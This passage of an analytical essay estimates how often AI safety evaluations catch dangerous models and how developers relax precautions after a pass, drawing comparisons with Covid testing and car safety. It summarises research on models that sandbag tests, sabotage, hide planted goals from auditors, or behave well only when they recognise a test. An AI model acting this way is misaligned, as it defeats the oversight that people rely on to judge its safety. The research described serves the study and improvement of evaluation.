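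This result is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups than expected, so the trial had too little data. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the internet-only group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

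These percentages are rare examples of a known detection power for an AI evaluation, though they apply only to effects of a stated size under the trial's conditions. They follow the pattern in Bova's model, in which larger dangers are easier to detect. The trial left out some obstacles that real misusers would face, such as obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory. But its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a more practised group might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. The result also becomes outdated quickly as models improve. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

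Results from written tests of biological knowledge would have been more alarming, because the leading models already outperformed experts on some of them. Developers who respond to such scores, or who add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, are in effect using a lower threshold for alarm, which makes them more likely to detect a dangerous system.

#### Models that hide what they can do

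A model could defeat an otherwise sound test of ability by deliberately doing badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors would notice. One team trained two models to hide some of their abilities during tests and prepared three harmless models as decoys. The other team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which.

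The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so the one catch is little evidence that they could tell sandbaggers from harmless models. In a second round, with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

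The exercise had more encouraging results for measuring ability than for detecting concealment. When the researchers retrained the sandbaggers on a single correct example of the test task, the hidden abilities returned in full. Testers who can do this can then measure a model's abilities without knowing whether it was hiding any. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities that models were trained to hide, as in this exercise, may be easier to recover than those a model hides for reasons of its own. The method also needs a correct example, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for an attack that humans have not yet invented.

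The second team faced opponents who were trying to fool it, so auditors may have more success against models that hide abilities by accident. Taylor and colleagues decline to infer a general detection rate because the study had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game.

### Evidence on misalignment

Auditors do well at detecting misaligned models that don't try to hide. For the experiment with 2,100 conversations, Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade audits. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real pre-release audits then examined these models and two harmless ones without knowing which were which. He identified all five correctly within two hours and was more than 97% confident about each of the three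 trained to sabotage.

Three successes out of three leave a wide margin of error. An auditor who caught only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row one time in twenty. The result also depended on the human, because the automated agent on its own drew attention to only one of the three saboteurs. Its summary averaged over thousands of conversations, which obscured the few incriminating ones. All three saboteurs would have stood out if the harmless models had behaved as well as the models Anthropic sells.

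Hidden misalignment is harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it also had the best of the additional tools.

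The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned system would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one type of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

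More tools did not always help. When the investigator could read the results of a separate automated audit, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found withholding information out of concern for animals in only 37, down from 60, apparently because it spent its time following the other audit's leads. Two investigators working separately, each with one source of evidence, might have found more than a single investigator with both.

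The benchmark is easier than a real audit because the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour and needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. A real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find. The benchmark is harder because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a limited budget for each investigation. Human teams did better in an earlier exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three out of four found the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its own grading.

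Unlike real audits, all these exercises have a known answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, on work that followed Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, describes two main obstacles to real audits. Audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to establish whether one caught everything. Testing audits on planted flaws helps with the second problem only if natural flaws resemble the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves clearer traces inside a model.

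### Pressure on detection in 2026

Outside testers increasingly lack the reasonable access and sufficient time that auditors had in the exercises above. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. In Bova's model, less thorough testing lowers *r*. If *r* fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of noticing a system one unit past the line would drop from 63% to 39%.

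Harder tests are also expensive to build. One evaluation company wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. It would have had to buy information about these for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the governments of Russia and North Korea. Many models already score so highly on existing tests of hacking ability that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

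Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. This weakens tests of tendencies more than tests of abilities. Testers can sometimes bring out an ability by retraining the model, but if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it would behave elsewhere. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

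Some tests may come too late even when they work. Barnett and Thiergart note that a misaligned system could do serious harm during training or while its developer uses it internally, before any pre-release evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued for testing during training for the same reason. Developers try to gain time by watching for precursors, milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them.

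A recent case shows how such a warning might come late. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that its models could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to extensive internal data and, according to KSL, concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how fast development was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions make this harder for others to check. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

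Reviewers have also found the evidence on misalignment weaker than Anthropic's conclusion suggested. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Both reviews show that informed outsiders would assign a lower *d* to some assessments than the developer's conclusions imply, but neither shows that a test missed a catastrophically dangerous system.

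### Defensible values of *d*

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not confidence intervals. They apply only when evaluators test for the relevant danger, since *d* is zero otherwise.

| Type of danger | Range for *d* | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that adds modestly to misuse | 0.3–0.7 | The novice trial of Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubled odds of success and 73% for a tripling |
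| Ability that adds greatly to misuse | 0.6–0.9 | Larger effects are easier to detect, and retraining restored every hidden ability in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues |
| Misalignment that the system does not hide | 0.3–0.95 | Treutlein and colleagues report three catches out of three with a human auditor, one out of three without |
| Misalignment that the system hides | 0–0.6 | The investigator of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 22–58% of runs, depending on the models and tools, and a system that recognises every test could escape entirely |

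The upper limits for misuse depend on testers having good access, enough time and permission to retrain the model. Testers with a few days and a shared connection might not reach even the lower limits, as GPT-4 Turbo's early score on exploiting software flaws suggests. A detection rate near 1 would require evidence that evaluators had thought of every serious route to harm, which no exercise with planted flaws can provide.

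The range for hidden misalignment has the weakest support. Its upper end comes from an investigator that knew there was something to find, and its lower end comes from an argument about what a capable system could do, not from a measured failure rate. Three of the four human teams in the earlier exercise found the flaw, a higher rate than the upper end, but four teams examining one model are weak evidence about other models.

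Choosing one *d* for all dangerous systems means weighting these ranges by each danger's share of the expected harm. If three quarters of the harm came from misuse, with *d* at 0.7, and the rest from hidden misalignment, with *d* at 0.2, the overall value would be about 0.58. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 0.33. People who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about detection power if they disagree about how much of the harm each danger will cause.

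## How far caution falls after a reassuring result

A weak test does little damage when the people using it know it is weak, because they keep most of their precautions after a pass. It does more damage when they overrate it or already wanted to drop the precautions. Nobody has measured how far AI developers relax their precautions after a pass. The best evidence comes from Covid-19 testing, where one researcher modelled how relaxing precautions could cancel the benefit of testing, and others recorded what people did after a negative result. Economists have also argued for fifty years about whether drivers of safer cars take more risks.

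### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. It runs a test that catches half of all dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 50 of those pass. So do 855 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 5.5% chance of being dangerous.

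Now suppose the developer believes that the test catches 95% of dangerous models. It expects only five dangerous models to pass, along with the 855 harmless ones, so it estimates a 0.6% chance that a model that passes is dangerous. That estimate is nearly ten times too low because the test catches fewer dangerous models than the developer believes.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. If *f* is the share of harmless systems that the test wrongly flags, then

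**odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)**

With the same 10% starting estimate and 5% false alarms, the rule gives these results:

| Detection power (*d*) | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

A developer that overestimates how many dangerous systems a test catches will underestimate the odds that a system that passes is dangerous. The size of the error depends on the share of dangerous systems the test misses. A developer that thinks a test catches 60% of them when it catches 50% understates the odds by a factor of only 1.25. One that mistakes a 90% test for a 99% test understates them by a factor of ten, although the remaining danger is smaller in that case.

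The error can grow much larger when a model passes several tests. A developer who believes that two tests are independent, and that each catches 95% of dangerous models, will put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.03% once it has passed both. If each test actually catches half of dangerous models and the two always give the same result, the second pass adds no information and the chance is still 5.5%, about 180 times the developer's estimate.

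A wrong estimate reduces caution only if it changes a decision. Suppose identity checks cost $1 million and would avert $50 million of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth keeping as long as the chance of danger is above 2%. After the model passes, a developer that knows the test's true power puts that chance at 5.5% and keeps the checks, while a credulous one puts it at 0.6% and drops them. If the checks cost $200,000, the threshold would be 0.4% and both developers would keep them.

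Incentives can lead a company to relax in the same way even if it doesn't misjudge the test. Suppose three quarters of the $50 million would fall on other people and the company ignored that part. The checks would then save the company only $12.5 million if the model were dangerous, so it would keep them only if the chance of danger were above 8%. It would keep them before the test, when the chance was 10%, and drop them afterwards, when it was 5.5%, even though it knew exactly how weak the test was. Better information about tests would reduce credulity but wouldn't fix this problem. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a company eager to launch has little reason to look for flaws in a test its model has just passed.

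### What reviewers made of Anthropic's assurances

Nobody knows the true detection power of a developer's tests, so nobody can measure how much the developer overestimates it. But outside reviewers have questioned how much Anthropic can conclude from its tests, and the company has published enough of its reasoning to make the disagreement clear.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had presented most of its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which a model could defeat by recognising them as tests. Two months later, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

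Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each ground alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them supports "very unlikely" only to the extent that they would not all be wrong together. Experience with earlier models depends partly on audits of those models, so a blind spot in Anthropic's audits could weaken both that argument and the alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

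When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report in October, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a correction that someone reading only the public version could not have made.

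How much anyone should relax depends on why the risk is low. If Anthropic has learned to train well-behaved models, some of the reassurance carries over to the next model, but none does if the current model is safe only because it is weak. Someone who accepts the company's conclusion but mistakes weakness for good training may therefore be justified in relaxing this year but not next year.

Outside reviewers can correct such mistakes only if people can trust what they publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. With that disclosure, readers at least know when they are seeing only part of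 the argument.

These reviews show that a developer and its reviewers can disagree about how much to infer from the same results, but none shows that Anthropic gave up a precaution because of a pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem, which is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made their models better behaved or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. If Cotra is right, a developer has no established way to determine how far to trust its own tests.

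Anthropic has made a similar point about its own claims. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Small choices in test design, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the results. Some tests also measure the wrong thing. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail people who needed help. Anthropic recommends that developers report their statistical uncertainty and the details of each test's set-up, which would help readers judge how far to trust a pass but would not reveal dangers that nobody tested for.

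Studies of trust suggest that the public needs such help. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that certification labels increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, even when the stakes were high. This is good only if the certified systems deserve the trust. Explaining how a system works may not protect people either. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Neither group studied developers deciding whether to keep a safeguard. Developers know far more about AI than these participants, but they also have more to gain from believing a good result.

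### Covid-19 screening

Skittrall (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, calculated how much people would have to relax their precautions for a testing programme to go from helpful to harmful. He modelled weekly screening of people without symptoms, using an accurate laboratory test. Under ideal conditions, with daily tests, rapid results and perfect cooperation, screening prevented 70% of transmission. Under realistic conditions it prevented only about 7%, because people tested less often, missed tests, waited for results and did not always isolate after testing positive.

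A change in behaviour can cancel such a small benefit. Skittrall considered people with minor symptoms who would otherwise have stayed at home, but might carry on as usual because a screening programme existed. Screening cut transmission by 6.7% if they all still isolated, but raised it by 13.7% if they all stopped. If the effect changes linearly between these two results, the benefit disappears when about a third of them stop isolating.

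When everyone with minor symptoms stopped isolating, screening prevented 7.3% of transmission instead of 6.7%, because there were more infectious people for it to find. But that 7.3% came off a total that had grown by almost 23%. A health department that counted only the infections its tests prevented would think the programme was improving as the epidemic got worse. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it dropped its other precautions and then took the growing number of dangers its tests caught as proof that the tests were working.

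In Skittrall's analysis, people relax because screening exists, even if they haven't had a negative result. The formula for the net effect leaves this out because it includes only relaxation after a pass. The AI equivalent would be a team that trained a model less carefully because it expected the evaluators to catch any problem. That would increase the danger even from models the test caught.

When testing is more frequent, people can relax more before its benefit is lost. Skittrall estimated that daily rapid self-tests would cut transmission by 25%, even though each test was less accurate than the laboratory version. If that figure still held when everyone with minor symptoms stopped isolating, transmission would be about 8% lower than with no screening. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a single test's accuracy is a poor guide to how much relaxation a testing programme can withstand.

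#### What happened in Liverpool

Pilot data from Liverpool, which offered rapid tests to everyone in the city, show how easily people could have overrated the tests. Of 3,026 people with valid results from both a rapid test and a laboratory test, 45 were infected according to the laboratory, and the rapid test caught 22 of them. Pugh and colleagues report that 99.23% of negative results were correct, but about 98.5% of the people were uninfected to begin with. A negative result roughly halved a person's chance of being infected, from 1.5% to 0.8%. Someone who believed that the test caught 95% of infections would have put the chance at about 0.08%, a tenfold error like the credulous developer's.

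Some institutions changed their policies when they saw measurements of *d*. Liverpool's health protection board paused its plan to let people with a negative rapid test visit care homes. France at first accepted this test from travellers arriving from Britain, but later stopped. Officials could obtain these measurements within weeks by giving the same people a better test. AI developers have no better test to compare theirs with, except in exercises where researchers plant the flaw themselves.

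Zhang and colleagues found that the programme reduced hospital admissions in Liverpool, so the feared reversal did not occur in the city as a whole. Some people may have relaxed, but the programme's benefits outweighed any harm this did, in a period when lockdown and other rules limited how far anyone could relax. The scheme elsewhere that combined rapid tests with reopening was followed by more cases, which suggests that those rules mattered.

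#### What people did after a negative result

Surveys measure relaxation more directly. *Vaccine-hesitant individuals accumulate additional COVID-19 risk due to divergent perception and behaviors* asked 1,388 people whether a negative test result would make it unnecessary to keep strictly to measures such as masks and distancing. For a laboratory test, 24.0% agreed at least partly, compared with 5.9% for a rapid test.

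So people were more willing to relax after the more accurate test, as they should be if they understand the difference, but they did not adjust enough to make the two tests equally safe. Suppose the laboratory test catches 95% of infections and the rapid test about 49%, as in Liverpool, and infected people relax after a negative result as often as those in the survey. Then out of every 100 infected people, about one would relax after a false negative from the laboratory test, compared with about three after a false negative from the rapid test.

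Among unvaccinated people, 24.6% were willing to drop the measures after a negative rapid test, compared with 4.1% of vaccinated people. The people most willing to relax therefore had the least other protection, which makes the result more worrying than the average alone. If the same is true of AI companies, the typical developer's caution will be a poor guide to the harm, because much of it may come from a few companies that have weak safeguards and treat every pass as permission to go faster.

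Interviews with people who had been in contact with a confirmed case are more reassuring. These contacts could take daily tests instead of isolating, and could go out for 24 hours after each negative result. According to *Engagement With Daily Testing Instead of Self-Isolating in Contacts of Confirmed Cases*, they did not regard a negative result as conclusive. Many kept their distance from others more than they had before the testing period, and some stayed at home anyway. An earlier survey of the same scheme found that people did more after a negative result than on days when they were trying to isolate, but few had more close contact than before testing began.

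These people were more careful than in ordinary life but less careful than they would have been in isolation, so whether they relaxed depends on the comparison. Isolation is the right comparison for the formula if they would have isolated without the tests. If many would have broken the rules, the tests reduced caution by less than they would have if everyone had complied.

*Perception of COVID-19 Testing in the Entire Population* asked people what they did straight after mass testing. The share who went home fell from 77.6% after the first round to 66.7% after the last, while the share who met people from outside their household whose test results they didn't know rose from 6.6% to 7.8%. Work was the most common reason for meeting, so many of these people might have gone out even without a test. People may have grown more relaxed between rounds as they got used to testing, or they may only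 have had more to do on the later date.

These answers probably make people look more careful than they were. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behavior Related to COVID-19 Testing*, a review, found fourteen studies of how people behaved after a result. Those that recorded behaviour day by day, or compared intentions with actions, more often reported poor compliance than those that asked about intentions. Most of that evidence concerns isolation after a positive result, but people who overstate how well they follow rules then may also understate how much they relax after a negative one. A developer's promise to stay careful after a model passes an evaluation probably also overstates how careful the developer will be.

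### Letting alarms restrict but not letting passes release

Liverpool's programme aimed to protect people at high risk, release people from quarantine sooner, and let people return to ordinary activities. Pugh and colleagues would drop the second and third aims, so that a negative result lifted no restrictions. They reason that an infected person who tests negative is more likely to spread the virus if the result exempts them from a rule that everyone else must follow.

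Their conditions are that health authorities use the test mainly to find infections, that it is a cost-effective way to do so, and that other measures can prevent widespread false reassurance. They also suggest testing mainly the people most likely to have caught the virus, but are not sure all this would be enough.

An online experiment offers limited evidence against their worry that openness about a test's weaknesses would discourage people from taking it. *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* randomly assigned 226 people to three groups, each given a different description of a test's accuracy. The share who said they would take a test was high in all three groups. The least favourable scenario described someone who had tested positive six days earlier and had been without symptoms for two days, and even then 71% of all participants said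 they would test. These choices were hypothetical, and the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. It also could not show whether people would keep testing for months if a negative result never brought them any benefit.

For AI, one-sided use of test results, in which a pass never removes a precaution, would protect against missed dangers but would also apply precautions to harmless models. In the example above, 905 models passed, including 50 dangerous ones. Keeping identity checks on all 905 at $1 million each would cost $905 million and avert $2.5 billion of harm, so it would be worthwhile. At $4 million each, the checks would cost $3.6 billion, more than the harm they would avert. The one-sided rule makes sense when precautions are cheap or dangers are severe, but less so for expensive precautions against modest dangers.

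Incentives are a bigger obstacle for companies than for people taking a Covid test. If a company can gain nothing from a pass and can only lose from an alarm, it has less reason to let anyone test its models thoroughly. While testing remains voluntary, a strict rule against relaxing precautions after a pass could reduce detection power as well as relaxation. Such a rule is more promising where the law requires tests or a company has already committed to them.

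### What drivers did with safer cars

The best-known claim that people cancel out a safety measure comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the safety devices the United States government required in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the rules had not reduced deaths. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

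Riskier driving was only part of Peltzman's explanation. He also argued that engineers had ignored the safety that car buyers would have demanded without any rules. For AI evaluations, the equivalent is counterfactual caution, the care that people would have taken without an evaluation. His result therefore doesn't prove that people relax completely, because it combines both effects.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset, but they did not settle the question. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws across the United States. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the federal road safety agency assumed, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. In 2006 Clifford Winston and colleagues found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries, which suggested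 that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

Drivers thus seem to offset much of the benefit of some safety devices and hardly any of the benefit of others, so no single figure from car safety can be used for *k*. Like the HIV drug comparison, this one also makes tests look better than they are, because a seat belt still protects a driver who speeds, while a test gives no protection by itself.

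### Whether these cases say anything about AI

AI safety researchers disagree about how much weight to give such precedents. In an online exchange, a critic argued that some research on supervising AI systems might do more harm than good by making people feel safer than they are. A researcher who favoured the work replied that the same argument would imply that most safety work in most fields had been harmful, which seems plainly false. Seat belts saved lives even though the people who introduced them probably spent little time worrying about risk compensation.

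The critic accepted that safety work had usually reduced risk in other fields, but thought relaxing caution was more dangerous with AI. People are used to assuming that whoever can build a thing knows how it might fail, but they can build AI systems without understanding them. The most worrying systems are also very general, so they could fail in many ways that nobody has listed. And some failures might be impossible to recover from. Engineers can correct a car's design after a run of crashes, and drivers can adjust their sense of the risk, but people might not survive the first serious loss of control over AI long enough to learn from it.

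The critic worried that such research would lower perceived risk much more than actual risk. Researchers would fix the problems they understood, and decision-makers would then feel safer about the problems researchers did not understand. Exaggerated fears elsewhere would not make up for this, since being too careful about fire does not stop anyone from drowning. The critic was concerned mainly with AI companies and governments, rather than users. In the car industry, the equivalent would be designers and regulators changing their plans once seat belts existed.

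The other researcher did not see why these differences would cause much risk compensation. He expected that if all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow, companies would develop more powerful systems about as fast as before, which would mean that the research was not reducing their caution much. He also separated risk compensation from the claim that weak safety measures reduce the will to adopt strong ones. This second effect matters only if strong measures are achievable, and he put the chance of a complete ban on the most advanced AI research below 5%.

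The critic and the defender came closest to agreement on coordination. The critic thought disaster likely without an unusual degree of international cooperation, whatever technical work researchers did. The defender rejected that assumption, but conceded that if it were true, much technical work would look harmful because it would weaken the will to cooperate. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what people would do if they felt less safe, which the evidence on seat belts cannot settle.

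The exchange concerned research that tries to make AI safer, and its arguments do not all apply equally well to evaluations. The general defence of safety work is weaker for evaluations, because an evaluation makes a system no safer until someone acts on a warning it produces. But a good evaluation can lower false confidence by exposing a problem that people had missed, and the critic favoured such work.

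The type of danger also matters. The critic thought past experience was a reasonable guide to misuse that leads to moderate disasters, and worried mainly about losing control of AI. The evidence on Covid and cars fits this view, because the errors there could be measured. Officials in Liverpool found out how weak the rapid test was by checking it against a better one, and researchers can count road deaths. A developer that overrates a test for small-scale fraud will soon learn of its mistake from cases of fraud. If it overrates a test for hidden misalignment, where the estimates of *d* were lowest, it may not find out until serious harm has occurred.

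### A range for relaxation

For a developer free to drop its precautions, values of *k* from about 0.1 to 0.8 seem defensible. The lower end lies between the 5.9% and 24.0% of people who said they would relax after a negative Covid test. Those figures are only a loose guide, because they don't measure how much caution each person would drop. The upper end is not based on a measurement, but allows for a company that has a launch date and a competitor and overestimates what its tests can find. Serious researchers in another field have defended even larger values, such as Peltzman's near-complete offset, but later work does not support treating them as typical.

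If a law or contract fixes the precautions in advance, *k* could be close to zero for them, whatever the developer believes. It could approach one for safeguards that a company has promised to install only if a test finds a dangerous ability, because a pass removes the reason to install them. The test then reduces caution only if the company would have installed those safeguards without it.

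## What would be done without evaluations, and what is done after an alarm

Counterfactual caution (*c*) and the response to an alarm (*a*) both depend on how willing developers and governments are to give up speed or money for safety. A company that never holds a model back has little caution to lose when a model passes its evaluations, but it is also unlikely to do much after an alarm. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about the response to alarms, though most of the published detail concerns one company, Anthropic. It is harder to estimate how much caution there would be without evaluations.

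### Why nobody can observe counterfactual caution

Once a company has tested a model, nobody can see what it would have done without the test. Its earlier plans are a guide, but people plan differently when they expect a test. For example, a team may put off deciding on identity checks until the results are in, but it might have added them anyway if there had been no test.

The answer also depends on whether we imagine removing one test or the whole field of AI evaluation. A company that cancels a single test still has its other tests and its published safety policies. If the field had never existed, those policies might not exist either, but a stricter law might. Someone deciding whether to run one more test needs an estimate of *c* for the first case, and someone deciding whether to fund the field needs one for the second.

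Practice before evaluations were common offers a rough comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. So at least one developer held back without an alarm. The harm such a delay averts depends on whether the model's replacement is delayed too. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, spread evenly over two years on the market. If its replacement still arrives on the original date, a six-month delay averts 25 units. If the replacement also arrives six months late, the model still spends two years on the market, and the delay averts nothing unless people use the time to prepare.

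Evaluations can also be compared with precautions that companies adopt before the results are in. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started the work when its latest model did not require the safeguards, because it expected that a later one might.

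Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). No incident had forced the move, but the company was worried partly because its new model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it probably knew that partly from testing. Counting all of this as caution without evaluations would therefore make *c* too high.

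Companies also sometimes release a model with less testing than usual. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic still restricted the model to approved partners, so that precaution did not depend on the British test. But American organisations did get access, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen without any testers.

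Opus 4 also shows how a company's own rules can make *c* high on paper. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Under such a rule, an untested model gets full precautions, which are removed if it passes the test. Anthropic said it might drop or adjust Opus 4's safeguards if further testing put the model below the threshold. But without evaluations, a company might never have made this promise, because it would have had no way out of an expensive commitment.

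### The case for low caution

If developers would release their models anyway, passing an evaluation does little to reduce their restraint. A commenter made this point in an online discussion of a mathematical model in which safer technology leads developers to take bigger risks. The commenter wrote that this effect requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are holding back a lot because they worry about safety. The commenter saw little sign of such restraint in AI and thought it might never develop, in which case safety work would simply reduce risk.

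The economist who built the model mostly agreed about the present, though he said he had no firm view on AI. He thought existing systems were not very dangerous, so safety worries were not holding developers back much. He saw a good chance of this changing once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits at a large risk. They would then have good reason to hold back, and so more restraint to lose. In 2026, after this exchange, developers withheld models and paused training, which fits his prediction better than the idea that restraint would never come.

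Competition still limits how much developers can hold back. Amodei has said that the technology cannot be stopped, because rival countries would continue and investors have put so much money into it. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If one of the more cautious developers feels this pressure, others probably hold back less.

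A low *c* makes a large difference to the result. In the unfavourable case above, where *c* was 0.6, testing added 0.30*pH* of expected harm. If *c* were 0.05 and everything else stayed the same, testing would remove about 0.06*pH*. But a developer with so little caution might not respond to alarms either. If *a* were also 0.05, testing would again add expected harm, but only about 0.01*pH*.

### The burden of proof

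The best argument for a high *c* is political. In March 2026, the critic who thinks evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies pointed out that leading experts had warned of human extinction from AI but disagreed about how likely it was, when it might happen and how to make AI safe. Given this uncertainty, the critic argued, companies should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone before they continue. Under outside evaluation, development continues unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, so the public bears the burden of proof.

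The critic found that ordinary people and many policymakers readily accepted the stricter rule. The critic also thought that people took evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that it was not urgent. If this is right, and evaluations also draw effort away from campaigning for the rule, people would be much more careful without evaluations. An earlier essay contains a milder version of this argument. Its author welcomed research on evaluations but objected to colleagues who would let companies release any model in which testers had found nothing wrong.

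Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a law would avert 90 of 100 units of harm from a dangerous system. Without the law, harm in the favourable case is 70 units if there are no evaluations and 53.5 if there are. If evaluations destroyed any chance of the law, they would do more harm than good only if that chance would otherwise have been above 27.5%. If they halved the chance, the threshold would be about 43%. The formula does not capture the loss of the law, because that loss would affect dangerous systems that tests catch as well as those they miss.

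Several people replied that evaluators make strict laws easier to pass and enforce. One said that evaluators had often contributed to existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and compared AI with American drug regulation, which developed in stages. Companies could once sell almost anything as medicine, and Congress did not require them to prove that drugs were safe and effective until 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster and decades of weaker rules that regulators could build on.

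Others questioned the stricter rule. Nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for an advanced AI system, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Some critics of evaluations would welcome a ban. But if it bound only careful developers, careless ones could take the lead, and the ban would then avert much less than 90% of the harm.

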